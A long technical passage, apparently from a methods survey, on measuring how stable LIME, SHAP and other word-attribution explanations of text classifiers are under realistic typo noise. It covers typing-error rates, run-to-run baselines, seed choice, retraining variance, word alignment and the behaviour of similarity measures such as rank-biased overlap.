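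Palin, Feit and colleagues (2019), in *How do People Type on Mobile Devices?*, repeated the task with 37,370 phone users and found an average uncorrected error rate of 2.34%. Autocorrect made little difference to the rate, which was 2.4% for people who used only autocorrect and 2.3% for people who used no typing aid. Of the errors that remained, 56% were replaced characters, 33% were missing characters and 11% were extra characters. A generator that chooses among these three types equally often therefore inserts about three times too many characters. The mix was different in the teenagers' messages, where missing letters were the most common of the 84 simple slips (35) and replaced letters were the least common (14).

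Both studies probably understate the errors in real messages. The volunteers had come to a typing-test website, knew the test was measuring their accuracy, and had the correct spelling in front of them. Someone who believes the word is "recieved" won't make that mistake while copying "received".

There is much less field data. *A glimpse of mobile text entry errors and corrective behaviour* (Komninos et al., 2018) studied everyday phone typing outside the laboratory. According to Palin and colleagues' summary, its 12 participants averaged about 34 keystrokes and 1.98 uncorrected words per session over 28 days. At five keystrokes to a word, that is more than a quarter of the words, far above any rate in the copying tasks. The study is weak evidence for a general rate because it had only 12 participants, who used a customised keyboard, but it is a reason not to treat 2.34% as an upper limit.

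Error rates also differ between groups of users. In *Exploring the Impact of Word Prediction Assistive Features on Smartphone Keyboards* (2024), blind users had an average uncorrected error rate of 3.2% on a standard phone keyboard and 2.4% with word prediction.

### What a 5% setting does to a message

Zhang and colleagues test at severities of 5%, 10% and 20%. For typos, these are percentages of characters. A message of 20 words and 100 characters therefore gets 5, 10 or 20 edits. Five edits in five different words damage a quarter of the message, and 20 edits come to one per word on average. Some edits fall in the same word, so the number of damaged words is a little lower. If each word takes up five characters including its space, and each character is altered with probability *p*, the expected number is

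$$20\,\big[1-(1-p)^5\big]$$

| Noise | Edits per 100 characters | Damaged words out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Desktop average | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Phone average | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| 5% setting | 5 | 4.5 |
| 10% setting | 10 | 8.2 |
| 20% setting | 20 | 13.4 |

At the teenagers' rate of 7.6% of words, a message of this length would contain 1.5 damaged words. The mildest typo setting is about twice the phone average and four times the desktop average. The harshest, 20%, is 17 times the desktop average, so its results describe text that almost nobody sends. The gap is wider for swapped letters, because the typing studies' measure counts one swap as two edits. Five swaps in 100 characters would be an error rate of 10% by that measure.

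The same percentage can mean different amounts of noise in different papers. Zhao and colleagues set the number of typos as a share of the words, so 10% puts two typos in the 20-word message. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, it puts in ten. Two typos is close to what phone users leave. A test report should state the average number of edits and of altered words per message, so that readers can compare noise levels directly.

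Low noise settings can leave short texts unchanged. Zhang and colleagues' formula rounds the number of altered words down, so at 5% a text of fewer than 20 words, such as the bank's 14-word message, gets no word-level edit. Marjanović and colleagues likewise leave a text unchanged until the setting amounts to at least one word. A deterministic explainer gives identical scores for identical texts, so these pairs make the explanations look more stable than they are. Testers should drop them or report how many there were.

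### Checking that the message still means the same

A noisy copy is only useful if a reader would understand it the same way and give it the same label. Typos can fail this test, just as rewording can. Jain, Day and Can (2026) point out in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* that a typo may alter the token boundaries, the clues in the wording or the meaning. They study a cleaner intervention, which splits the same string into different tokens without changing a letter. Users don't do this, but because the meaning can't have changed, it is a useful control when the tester can feed tokens to the model directly.

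Test noise should leave numbers unchanged, since a typo that turns a $500 refund into a $50 one leaves no sign of an error. Hagiwara and Mita had fluent speakers label 200 edits in each of three languages, and the speakers judged that edits to numbers alone always changed the meaning. MulTypo skips digits and number words for this reason, although its designers admit this makes the noise slightly less realistic.

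Automatic synonym replacement is less reliable than its name suggests. Marjanović and colleagues give an example in which "an artful intelligent film" becomes "an disingenous sound film". The program used the wrong sense of "artful" and turned praise into something close to an accusation. Their rules also let it replace "fruit" with "berry", and swap one person's name or punctuation mark for another. Even so, it could alter only about 16% of the words in their film-review sentences and 18% in their tweets. "Synonym noise at 50%" therefore changes far fewer words than typo noise at 50%, so comparing the two at the same nominal setting makes synonym noise look less disruptive than it is.

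Safeguards on deletion and reordering tend to be weak. Zhang and colleagues require that at least one content word survive a deletion. Deleting 20% of the 14-word bank complaint removes two words, and there is a one-in-seven chance that "never" is one of them. Losing "never" reverses the complaint's meaning, but the result still passes the check. Shuffling can turn "your agent threatened to close" into "your threatened agent to close", which makes the agent the victim.

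A trained filter helps but isn't enough on its own. Hagiwara and Mita's classifier separates typo corrections from changes of meaning using three features: how much more fluent the text became, how many characters changed, and whether only numbers changed. Its precision on English was 0.874, so about one in eight of the edits it accepted as typo corrections changed the meaning. If a stability test had that share of bad pairs, some of the explanations it counted as unstable would have changed correctly, because the message meant something different. Someone therefore has to read a sample of the pairs and report how many change the meaning.

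The label needs a separate check because noise can be a clue to it. Marjanović and colleagues found disguised insults such as "h0e" in the hateful and offensive posts of a hate-speech dataset, but no comparable spellings in the neutral ones. Replacing letters with digits in a neutral post may therefore add real evidence that the post is hateful or offensive.

With an LLM classifier, the noise must stay inside the user's message. Zhang et al. and Zhao et al. both leave the prompt's instructions untouched. A typo in the instructions or the list of labels changes the task, and users don't type that part.

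### Random typos and chosen ones

Let *d*(*x*, *x′*) be the difference between the explanations of a clean text *x* and a noisy copy *x′*. A test with randomly placed typos estimates an average, while a search for the most damaging typo estimates a maximum over the set *A*(*x*) of permitted edits:

$$\text{average}=\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim\text{noise}}\,[d(x,x')],\qquad \text{worst case}=\max_{x'\in A(x)} d(x,x')$$

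Suppose a message has 300 possible single typos and six of them change its top-ranked word. A typo chosen at random changes that word 2% of the time, but an exhaustive search always finds one that does. A bank needs the average to know how many of its reviewers will see a highlight altered by ordinary typing. The worst case matters if somebody might craft a message to mislead the reviewer, and it also shows whether any permitted typo can change the explanation.

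A simpler way to choose an edit is to put the noise on the most important word without searching for the worst typo. Marjanović and colleagues compare random placement with placement by two importance rankings, one based on the words human annotators marked as important and one based on the model's gradients. This tests how much the explanation depends on the model recognising its key words.

A test that places typos at random also has to define "random". In the bank's message, a typo lands on "threatened" 7% of the time if the program gives every word an equal chance, 11% under MulTypo's square-root rule, and 15% if it gives every letter an equal chance. Long words are often content words, so this choice can change the measured stability even when the number of typos is the same.

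### Writers and languages that the usual noise misses

Informal phrasing and dialect are hard to generate, and existing attempts are limited. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) includes informal noise and a "colloquial" version with discourse particles from several varieties of English. The two differ only in the marker at the end of the sentence, so they don't capture dialect differences in grammar and vocabulary. The experiment measures changes in the verdicts of LLM judges, not in word attributions.

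Typo generators miss most of the errors that second-language writers make. In three collections of learner English that Hagiwara and Mita cite, misspellings are only 9% to 13% of all errors. Many of the rest are grammatical errors, such as a missing article or the wrong preposition, which often leave every word correctly spelled. Mitton (1987), in *Spelling checkers, spelling correctors and the misspellings of poor spellers*, found that a high proportion of native speakers' errors in free writing matched some other dictionary word. A generator that produces only non-words leaves out both kinds of error.

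Other languages have errors with no English counterpart. The Polish tests in *Evaluating LLMs Robustness in Less Resourced Languages with Proxy Models* include diacritic and spelling errors as well as keyboard slips. In Japanese, people type a word's sound and software converts it into characters, so a slip can produce a correctly spelled but wrong word. One edit in the GitHub corpus changes a blog's "header and fell" to "header and footer", since the Japanese words for "fell" and "footer" sound the same. MulTypo concentrates on alphabet-based scripts and does not include these conversion errors.

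Dictated messages contain speech-recognition errors as well as ordinary spelling noise. *Beyond Clean Text* (2026) tests Bangla event-detection models on both, using real speech-recognition output, and encoder models trained on clean news lost considerable accuracy. A bank whose customers dictate their messages would learn little from a test with keyboard typos. It would do better to collect a few hundred customer messages, have people correct them, and use the pairs of original and corrected messages to choose the types and amounts of noise for a larger test.

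## Measuring how much the explainer varies on unchanged text

LIME and most versions of SHAP delete words at random, so their explanations can vary between runs on the same text. A tester who runs the explainer once on the clean message and once on the misspelt copy can't separate this variation from the effect of the typo. The tester therefore has to measure the variation on unchanged text first.

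Suppose that with unlimited samples LIME would score "threatened" at 0.29 and "refund" at 0.25 in the bank's message. A run of ordinary length adds an independent, normally distributed error to each score, with a standard deviation of 0.03. "Refund" then ranks first in 17% of runs, and two runs disagree about the top word 29% of the time. A test that compared one run before a typo with one run after it would therefore report a flip rate of 29% even if the typo had no effect.

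### How large the variation can be

Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, ran Kernel SHAP with five random seeds on BERT classifiers. They used 500 Yelp restaurant reviews and 500 sentence pairs from MNLI, where the model labels the relation between the two sentences. The rank correlation below is 1 when two runs rank the words in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated.

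| Samples | Rank correlation, Yelp | Top-5 words shared, Yelp | Seconds per review | Rank correlation, MNLI | Top-5 words shared, MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.04 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.06 | 1.0 |
| 200 | 0.16 | 1.1 | 3 | 0.24 | 1.8 |
| 2,000 | 0.37 | 2.5 | 33 | 0.52 | 3.2 |
| 8,000 | 0.63 | 3.7 | 123 | 0.76 | 4.1 |

With 200 samples, two runs on the same review share about one of their top five words. The SHAP software defaults to 2*d* + 2,048 samples for *d* features, according to *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024). That is 2,348 samples for a text of 150 tokens, so a tester who keeps the default on restaurant reviews should expect two runs to share only about half of their top five words.

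Explanations vary more on longer texts. Yang and colleagues found that the rank correlation had already fallen markedly at 20 tokens and kept falling as texts got longer. A baseline for this variation measured on short messages is therefore too low for long ones.

### Setting the baseline

The tester can establish the baseline in four steps:

1. Choose clean texts of the same kind and length as those in the noise test, and explain each one several times. Change only the random seed.
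2. Compare every pair of runs, using the same measure that the noise test will use.
3. Raise the number of samples and repeat, until a further increase makes little difference.
4. Explain the noisy copies with that number of samples, and report how far they differ alongside the variation that remains on the clean texts.

If *e<sub>a</sub>*(*x*) is the explanation of text *x* in run *a*, *R* is the number of runs and *d* is the measure of difference, the baseline is the average over all pairs:

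$$B(x)=\frac{2}{R(R-1)}\sum_{a<b} d\big(e_a(x),e_b(x)\big)$$

*When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) averages rank correlations in this way for LIME explanations of document images. For text, *More Than Words* uses ten runs, which make 45 pairs, and takes the median overlap of the top-ranked words. The effect of the noise is the average difference between clean and noisy runs, minus the baseline. The noisy copy may vary more from run to run than the clean text, so it is safer to measure the variation in both and subtract the average.

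Using the same measure throughout matters because some measures barely detect the variation. At 25 samples, the mean squared difference between Yang and colleagues' Yelp scores rounds to 0.00, although the scores rank the words in almost unrelated orders. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem on loan data. For one neural network, the distance between two runs' scores almost never exceeded the paper's reference value for random disagreement, yet the top-ranked feature differed in 43% of the pairs of runs. Part of that variation came from the data rows that SHAP drew at random to fill in absent features. Text explainers that replace absent words with a fixed placeholder avoid this source of variation.

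The number of samples needed is hard to guess. *S-LIME* (2021) ran LIME 100 times on one case from a breast cancer dataset and found that only three features appeared in every run. It concludes that it is hard to tell how many more samples would be enough without repeating the experiment. For SHAP, Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, proved that the variance of an unbiased version of KernelSHAP shrinks as 1/*n* with *n* samples, and their experiments suggest that the standard version behaves similarly. They also show how to estimate the variance during a run and forecast how many samples a given accuracy will take. The *shapr* (2025) package likewise estimates the variance as it runs, adding samples in rounds until the estimate is small enough.

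Under the 1/*n* rule, halving the standard deviation takes four times as many samples. In the bank example, this would cut disagreement about the top word from 29% to 6%. Going from 1,000 to 4,000 samples halves the standard deviation, but halving it again takes 16,000, so the curve can look flat while the scores still vary. Words with nearly equal scores keep swapping ranks the longest.

The choice of seeds can also skew the comparison between original and altered data. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) studied a classifier that predicts income from census data and replaced each person's exact age with the midpoint of an age range. This changed LIME's score for age more than a rerun on unchanged data did in only two of six versions. The median rank correlation between the original and altered data was at least 0.986, compared with 0.944 between two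 runs on the original data. The correlation with altered data was higher because Patel used the same seed for the original and altered data but different seeds for the reruns, so only the reruns contained the full sampling error.

Using the same seed for the clean and noisy copies helps isolate the effect of a typo, because LIME then deletes the same words from both and much of the sampling error cancels out. This works only if both copies have the same number of distinct words. If someone misspells one of two occurrences of "account", LIME counts an extra distinct word and the random deletions no longer match. To estimate how often reviewers would see a highlight change, the tester should use different seeds for the two copies, unless the bank's system always uses the same one. Fixing the seed in the live system makes reruns identical, but the highlighted word may still depend on which seed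 the developer picked.

### LIME with no edit, random edits and chosen edits

Burger and colleagues measured how much LIME's explanations vary on unchanged text before testing how far edits could move them. They trained DistilBERT, BERT and RoBERTa on film reviews averaging 230 tokens, symptom descriptions averaging 29, and texts for gender classification averaging 11. They used the LIME implementation in the ELI5 package, which draws 5,000 samples by default and does not fix the random seed.

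Burger and colleagues first varied the number of samples LIME used between 1,000 and 7,000 and compared each explanation with the one at the default 5,000. The average similarity was 71.5% for film reviews, 84% for symptom descriptions and 82% for the very short texts. These figures combine the random differences between runs with the larger errors at low sample counts. On film reviews, small changes in the sample count changed the explanations a lot below about 4,000 samples and much less above that. Burger and colleagues argue that an earlier study greatly overestimated LIME's instability because it used only 500 samples. They did little testing above 5,000, so their results don't show how small the variation could become with more samples.

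The main experiment used 4,500 samples for film reviews, 2,500 for symptom descriptions and 1,500 for the very short texts. It compared explanations under three main conditions: no edit, random replacement of words with similar ones, and replacements chosen by an automated search to disturb the explanation. The search had to preserve the label and approximate meaning, and it measured the disturbance with rank-biased overlap, a similarity measure that gives more weight to the top ranks. The table gives the share of top-ranked words that stayed in the top group.

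| Texts | Classifier | No edit | Random edits | Chosen edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (top 5) | DistilBERT | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| | BERT | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| | RoBERTa | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Symptom descriptions (top 3) | DistilBERT | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| | BERT | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| | RoBERTa | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Very short texts (top 2) | DistilBERT | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
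| | BERT | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| | RoBERTa | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.78 |

In the first row, LIME replaces 17% of the top words in a film review's explanation when nobody edits the text, and 16% after random edits. Without the "no edit" column, the 16% would look like an effect of the edits. Averaged over the three classifiers, random edits lowered the share of top words kept by only 0.02 on film reviews and symptom descriptions, which are longer, but by 0.14 on the very short texts. The effect of random edits therefore clearly exceeded LIME's own variation only on the short texts.

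For film reviews, the results on the order of the top words are less reassuring. Burger and colleagues measure how much these words are reordered, with 0 meaning no change. For DistilBERT, this measure rose from 0.34 with no edit to 0.50 with random edits and 0.65 with chosen ones. For RoBERTa, random edits left it at 0.52. So even with a baseline, the conclusion can depend on the measure and the classifier.

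Some of the drop on the very short texts may be justified. Replacing a word or two in an 11-token text changes much of its content, and the random versions were less similar in meaning to the originals (0.81 to 0.82 on a scale where 1 is identical) than the chosen versions (0.89 to 0.91). This may also be why random edits caused almost as large a drop on these texts as chosen ones did.

All these edits replaced words. A replacement is usually a correctly spelled word that the tokenizer can handle, whereas a typo often makes the tokenizer split a word into pieces, so these effect sizes do not apply to typos. The "no edit" column is more useful for typo tests. With similar reviews, classifiers and LIME settings, a tester should expect about one in six of the top five words to change even when the text stays the same.

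### Explainers without random sampling

Leave-one-out and Integrated Gradients give the same scores on every run if the classifier returns the same outputs. Integrated Gradients is inaccurate with too few steps, but the error is the same each time.

SHAP can also avoid sampling. Its *Exact explainer* queries every combination of present and absent words, so it suits only short texts, because even 14 words need 16,384 combinations. The partition method in the SHAP software arranges the words in a tree and divides the credit between branches, then within them. This produces Owen values, a variant of Shapley values for grouped features. With a balanced tree, the computation needed for exact Owen values grows with the square of the number of words, which for 14 words is only 196. The result is repeatable if the tree, the placeholder for absent words and the limit on queries stay the same. But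 the software can build a new tree for each input, so a typo that adds tokens may change the grouping as well as the model's response. A tester should check whether the grouping changed.

The baseline for these explainers should be zero, and rerunning them on a few texts is enough to confirm it. This check matters most with a language model accessed over the internet, because such services can return slightly different probabilities for the same prompt. When they do, even leave-one-out varies between runs.

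### Variation from retraining the classifier

Training also involves chance. The random seed determines the starting weights of the classification layer, the order of the training examples, and which neurons the training procedure switches off at each step. Two classifiers trained on the same data with different seeds can therefore predict the same label but rely on different words.

Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, trained pairs of classifiers that differed only in the starting weights of the layers added to the pretrained model. For texts that both classifiers labeled the same way, they compared the top-ranked quarter of tokens from each. The overlap, measured as the tokens in both top quarters divided by the tokens in at least one, averaged 56% for Integrated Gradients and 65% for SHAP over four datasets and four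 models. Integrated Gradients does no sampling, so its differences came from the classifiers, while the SHAP figure also includes sampling error.

In *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2024) studied the whole spread of explanations by training CamemBERT, a French relative of BERT, 200 times to separate news from opinion articles. Accuracy ranged only from 93.1% to 96.6%, but on two short texts the correlations between the models' explanations were about 0.15 and 0.39. For one passage, two versions of the model emphasised punctuation and conjunctions, while a third emphasised "parties", "government" and "European Union".

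How much retraining changes a model's explanations depends on the task. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, trained 200 models per task and kept those with similar accuracy, which left 100 in the first experiment. They used a deterministic explainer, so all the variation came from training, and measured how well each model's explanation correlated with the average of the others. When the classes differed only in whether a ten-word sentence contained "John" or "James", the correlation was close to 1. Shuffling the words lowered it slightly. When a random word replaced "James" in the second class, the correlation for that class fell to around 0.7, because no particular word marked it.

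The largest difference was between two real tasks, sorting scientific abstracts by field and separating news from opinion. Loncour and colleagues suggest that explanations were steadier for the abstracts because their vocabulary separates the classes more clearly, but the two sets of texts also differed in length and language. By the same reasoning, a bank's classifier might have steadier explanations for urgent complaints, which contain words like "threatened", than for routine messages, which it may recognise by the absence of such words.

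Retraining does not affect a typo test on one fixed classifier, but a finding from one trained copy of BERT may not hold for another. A claim about BERT in general therefore needs tests on several copies, each with its own baseline. Hwang and colleagues separate the effects of retraining and the explainer by changing the training seed while holding the explainer's settings fixed, then changing the explainer's seed while holding the classifier fixed. In their tests on tabular data, retraining generally caused more disagreement on datasets with fewer than 1,000 records, and the explainer caused more on datasets with about 45,000. A bank that retrains its classifier every month should run the same comparison on its own messages, because highlights may move after an update even when the customer's text contains no typo.

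## Matching words and scoring the difference between two explanations

How far apart two explanations appear depends on which words the tester treats as the same word and on which formula compares the lists. Take a customer of an online shop who writes "box broken, courier never came, refund late", and a noisy copy in which "broken" has become "brokn". The classifier labels both as complaints, and an explainer gives these invented scores:

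| Word | Clean score | Clean rank | Noisy score | Noisy rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| refund | 0.30 | 1 | 0.27 | 2 |
| late | 0.28 | 2 | 0.29 | 1 |
| broken / brokn | 0.20 | 3 | 0.15 | 3 |
| courier | 0.12 | 4 | 0.11 | 4 |
| never | 0.08 | 5 | 0.06 | 6 |
| box | 0.05 | 6 | 0.09 | 5 |
| came | 0.02 | 7 | 0.02 | 7 |

### Finding each word's partner

A program that compares spellings treats "broken" and "brokn" as unrelated words. If the noise misspells 10% of the words at random, it reports a flip rate of about 10% even for a perfectly stable explainer, because the top word is misspelt in a tenth of the texts.

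Comparing positions solves this problem for typos but fails when words go missing or move. If the customer leaves out "box", "refund" moves from sixth place to fifth, and the program counts a change of top word even though the top word is still "refund". Zhang and colleagues define the top word by its index in the text, and their paper describes no step that aligns the two versions. If their code follows the formula literally, some of the flips they count after deleting or shuffling words come from words that only moved.

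The safest method is to have the noise program record which original word each word in the copy came from. Real messages with corrections have no such record, so the tester needs an alignment program. It turns one text into the other by matching, inserting and deleting words with the lowest total penalty, where the penalty for a match is the share of letters that differ. Matching "broken" with "brokn" has a penalty of one sixth, while matching it with "courier" has a penalty of nearly 1. This alignment runs from left to right and misses reordered words, so the tester has to match those by spelling first.

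Some noise breaks the one-to-one match between words in the clean and noisy messages. *perturber* (2026), a service that generates noisy text, can merge neighbouring words and drop apostrophes. "Refundlate" matches two words in the clean message, so the fair comparison is between its score and the score "refund" and "late" get when the explainer removes them together. A dropped apostrophe turns "it's" into "its", which may already occur elsewhere in the message, so matching by spelling could pair the wrong words.

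Such collisions affect LIME because it treats all occurrences of a word as one by default. In an example from Burger and colleagues, the edit replaces "think" in a tweet with "thinking", a word the tweet already contains. "Thinking" then rises from fifth to first in LIME's list, but its new score covers both occurrences, so it isn't comparable with the old one. Giving each occurrence its own score avoids this problem.

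A deleted word has no match in the noisy text. A program that deletes 20% of the words at random removes the top word from about a fifth of the texts, and those texts count as flips however good the explainer is. It is clearer to report those texts separately and to compare only the remaining words in the others.

### Seven measures on one pair

After matching, let *A<sub>k</sub>* and *B<sub>k</sub>* be the top *k* words of the clean and noisy explanations, and let *s<sub>i</sub>* and *s′<sub>i</sub>* be the two scores of word *i*. Flip rate and top-*k* overlap look only at the top of the lists:

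$$\text{FR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\text{top}(x_i)\neq\text{top}(x'_i)\big],\qquad J_k=\frac{|A_k\cap B_k|}{|A_k\cup B_k|}$$

The two rank correlations use the order of all *n* words. Spearman's ρ depends on how many ranks each word moves, *D<sub>i</sub>*. Kendall's τ counts the pairs of words that keep their order (*C*) and the pairs that swap (*S*):

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i D_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},\qquad \tau=\frac{C-S}{n(n-1)/2}$$

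Cosine similarity compares the scores themselves. Pearson correlation is the same formula after subtracting each list's average score:

$$\cos(s,s')=\frac{\sum_i s_i s'_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i s_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i s_i'^2}}$$

Rank-biased overlap takes the share of words in common at every depth *d* and gives less weight to each further depth:

$$\text{RBO}=(1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{k}p^{\,d-1}\,\frac{|A_d\cap B_d|}{d}$$

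The parameter *p* lies between 0 and 1, and a small *p* concentrates the weight at the top of the list. Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, link *p* to how many items a reader looks at on average, which is 5 when *p* is 0.8 and 10 when *p* is 0.9. The same formula, 1/(1 − *p*), gives 2 items when *p* is 0.5.

The table gives the results for the complaint. In the "unmatched" column, "broken" and "brokn" count as different words, and each scores zero in the text where it does not occur.

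| Measure | Unmatched | Matched | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top word | Flips | Flips | Every other word, and how close the top two are |
| Top-5 overlap | 3/7 = 0.43 | 4/6 = 0.67 | Order within the list, and the scores |
| Spearman | 0.36 | 0.93 | The scores, and whether a change is at the top or the bottom |
| Kendall | 0.21 | 0.81 | The same |
| Pearson | 0.63 | 0.97 | A general rise or fall in the scores |
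| Cosine | 0.85 | 0.99 | A proportional rise or fall in the scores |
| Rank-biased overlap (*p* = 0.5, to depth 5) | 0.40 | 0.46 | The scores, and words below depth 5 |

With correct matching, the same pair of explanations fails on top-word agreement, scores in the middle on rank-biased overlap and is almost perfect on cosine similarity. Missing matches lower the rank correlations most, because "broken" falls to last place in one list and "brokn" is last in the other. Dropping both words would raise Spearman back to 0.89, but the measure would then no longer cover the misspelt word.

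Rank correlations treat swapping "refund" and "late" the same as swapping "never" and "box", even though a reviewer would hardly notice the second swap. In a 200-word review, most words have scores near zero and their order is close to arbitrary, so a low correlation may come from words that nobody notices. Kendall is more sensitive to swaps between neighbours in the ranking, according to *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That paper uses tabular data and ranks features by the absolute value of their scores. Under this ranking, a word that goes from 0.20 to −0.20 keeps its rank even though it now counts against the label. *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025) pairs Kendall on absolute values with Pearson on signed values, which does reflect the change in sign.

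Cosine similarity, which *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) uses to measure LIME's stability, depends mostly on the largest word scores. It also stays at 1 if noise cuts every score in half. A tester who wants to know whether the words have lost influence also has to report the size of the scores.

Top-5 overlap changes in large steps, falling from 1 to 0.67 when one word is replaced and to 0.43 when two are. Burger and colleagues (2023) reported the share of top words kept, which is 0.80 when one of five words changes, so the two measures are not interchangeable. Overlap also depends on the length of the text. Two top-5 lists from a seven-word message always share at least three words, so after matching, the overlap can't fall below 0.43. Two random top-5 lists share 1.25 words on average in a 20-word text and 0.125 in a 200-word one.

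The rank-biased overlap formula above stops at depth *k*, so two identical five-word lists score 0.97 at *p* = 0.5 but only 0.41 at *p* = 0.9. The usual remedy is to assume that the overlap at depth *k* stays the same at all later depths and add *p<sup>k</sup>* times that overlap. Identical lists then score 1, and the matched complaint scores 0.49 at *p* = 0.5 and 0.77 at *p* = 0.9. *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?* (2025) uses average overlap, which weights each depth equally and has no parameter *p*. The matched complaint scores 0.76 on that measure.

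Burger and colleagues chose rank-biased overlap for their 2023 study partly because it can compare lists with different words and lengths. They also say it accounts for feature weights, but *p* and the ranks determine those weights, not the explainer. The measure therefore gives the same score whether the top word leads the second by 0.30 to 0.28 or by 0.60 to 0.02.

The same average over many texts can result from a few large changes or many small ones. An average top-5 overlap of 0.90 over 100 texts can mean that 10 lists have no words in common with the originals, or that 30 lists each lost one word. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, describes the mean as the most natural summary and the minimum as a way to express the worst case. The full distribution shows both the average and the worst case.

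### How the measure changes the verdict

Burger, Walter and Le (2024) tested how much conclusions about LIME depend on the similarity measure in *The Effect of Similarity Measures on Accurate Stability Estimates*. They reused the word-replacement search from the 2023 study, but counted a search as successful once the similarity fell below a set threshold. They ran it on DistilBERT with 50 texts for each combination of measure and threshold. The table shows the share of successful searches on the symptom descriptions.

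| Measure | Below 30% | Below 40% | Below 50% | Below 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same word in the same position ("Kendall") | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Spearman's footrule (total of rank changes) | 0.18 | 0.58 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| List overlap | 0.06 | 0.52 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| List overlap weighted by LIME's scores | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Rank-biased overlap, *p* = 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
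| Rank-biased overlap, *p* = 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.28 |

At the 50% threshold, attacks on LIME succeed 98% of the time when scored by list overlap, but almost never when scored by the weighted version of the same measure. At a 30% threshold, the success rate by list overlap is only 6%. Each figure is based on only 50 texts, so gaps of ten points mean little, but these gaps are far larger.

Similarity scores for a single pair of explanations can vary just as widely. In one symptom description, the search changed "vomit" to "puked" and "a lot" to "a lots". LIME ranked "heartburn" first both times, with a higher score after the edit. The similarity of the two explanations was 0.10 by the position count, 0.50 by the footrule, 0.72 by list overlap, 0.75 by rank-biased overlap at *p* = 0.5, and 0.90 by weighted list overlap.

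Burger, Walter and Le conclude that Kendall's τ is far too sensitive for comparing explanations. However, the formula in their paper counts the positions that hold different words, while Kendall's τ counts the pairs of words whose order changes. If the fifth word of a five-word list moves to the top, all five positions change, but only 4 of the 10 pairs change order. For the top five words of the complaint, the position count gives a similarity of 0.40 after matching. Their result is therefore a reason to avoid the position count, but they did not test Kendall's τ itself.

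They also warn that thresholds near 70% come close to LIME's own variation on some datasets. A tester who needs a pass mark should therefore derive it from the baseline runs.

Part of the apparent instability comes from treating a synonym as an unrelated word. Burger (2025), in *Quantifying True Robustness*, gives partial credit for replaced words. A function Syn rates the similarity of a word *a* and its partner *m*(*a*) from 0 to 1, with 1 for identical words and 0 for a word without a partner. With *r* replaced pairs, the weighted overlap is

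$$J_W=\frac{\sum_{a\in A}\text{Syn}\big(a,m(a)\big)}{|A\cup B|-r}$$

If all three words in a list change and their partners rate 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the ordinary overlap is 0 and the weighted one is 0.6. Burger rescored the edits from the earlier searches, once with similarities from word vectors and once with a thesaurus that rates each pair as either 1 or 0. These are the success rates on the symptom descriptions, averaged over the four thresholds:

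| Measure | Unweighted | Word vectors | Thesaurus |
|---|---|---|---|
| List overlap | 0.64 | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| Spearman's footrule | 0.67 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Position count | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Rank-biased overlap, *p* = 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Rank-biased overlap, *p* = 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.08 |

Some of this drop comes from the method itself, because partial credit generally raises the similarity and the search was not optimized against the weighted measure. A search guided by that measure might find other edits that still succeed. The weighted footrule is also too lenient, because it adds no penalty for a replaced word that keeps its rank, however poor the synonym. Separately, word vectors can place opposites such as "good" and "bad" close together, because opposites often appear in similar contexts.

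The tester doesn't need to estimate similarity for typos. "Brokn" is a misspelling of "broken", so the two count as the same word, Syn is 1, and the formula gives the matched overlap of 0.67. Partial credit is more useful for slang and paraphrases, which replace the original word with a different one.

Burger, Walter and colleagues (2025) report both sets of results together in *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models*. All three papers draw on the same searches, so they amount to one experiment with one explainer, one classifier and two English datasets. Like the 2023 results, these success rates do not apply to typos.

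### Changed labels and near-ties

When noise changes the label, the two explanations are for different predictions, such as "complaint" and "enquiry". Testers therefore often compute the flip rate only over texts that keep their label. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model changed its label in about 4% of cases, and leaving these out lowered its flip rate from 0.147 to 0.125. This implies that the top word changed in roughly 70% of the cases left out.

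Comparing only texts whose label stayed the same removes the texts that the noise affected most, and it removes different texts for each classifier. It is best to report both flip rates and the share of labels that changed. Another option is to explain the original label in both versions, which keeps every text in the comparison. The probability can also fall sharply without changing the label, for example from 0.95 to 0.51, so it is best to report the average change in probability too.

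Many flips come from near-ties. In the complaint, "refund" led "late" by only 0.02 on the clean text and trailed it by 0.02 on the noisy one. A stricter count registers a flip only if the old top word, *t*, now trails the new one by more than a margin δ:

$$\max_j s'_j-s'_t>\delta$$

With δ = 0.03, the complaint no longer counts as a flip. For explainers that sample at random, the baseline runs can be used to set δ. The plain flip rate still matters if the reviewer's screen highlights only one word, since the reviewer will see "late" instead of "refund" however small the gap between their scores. Showing both words when their scores are that close would avoid the problem.

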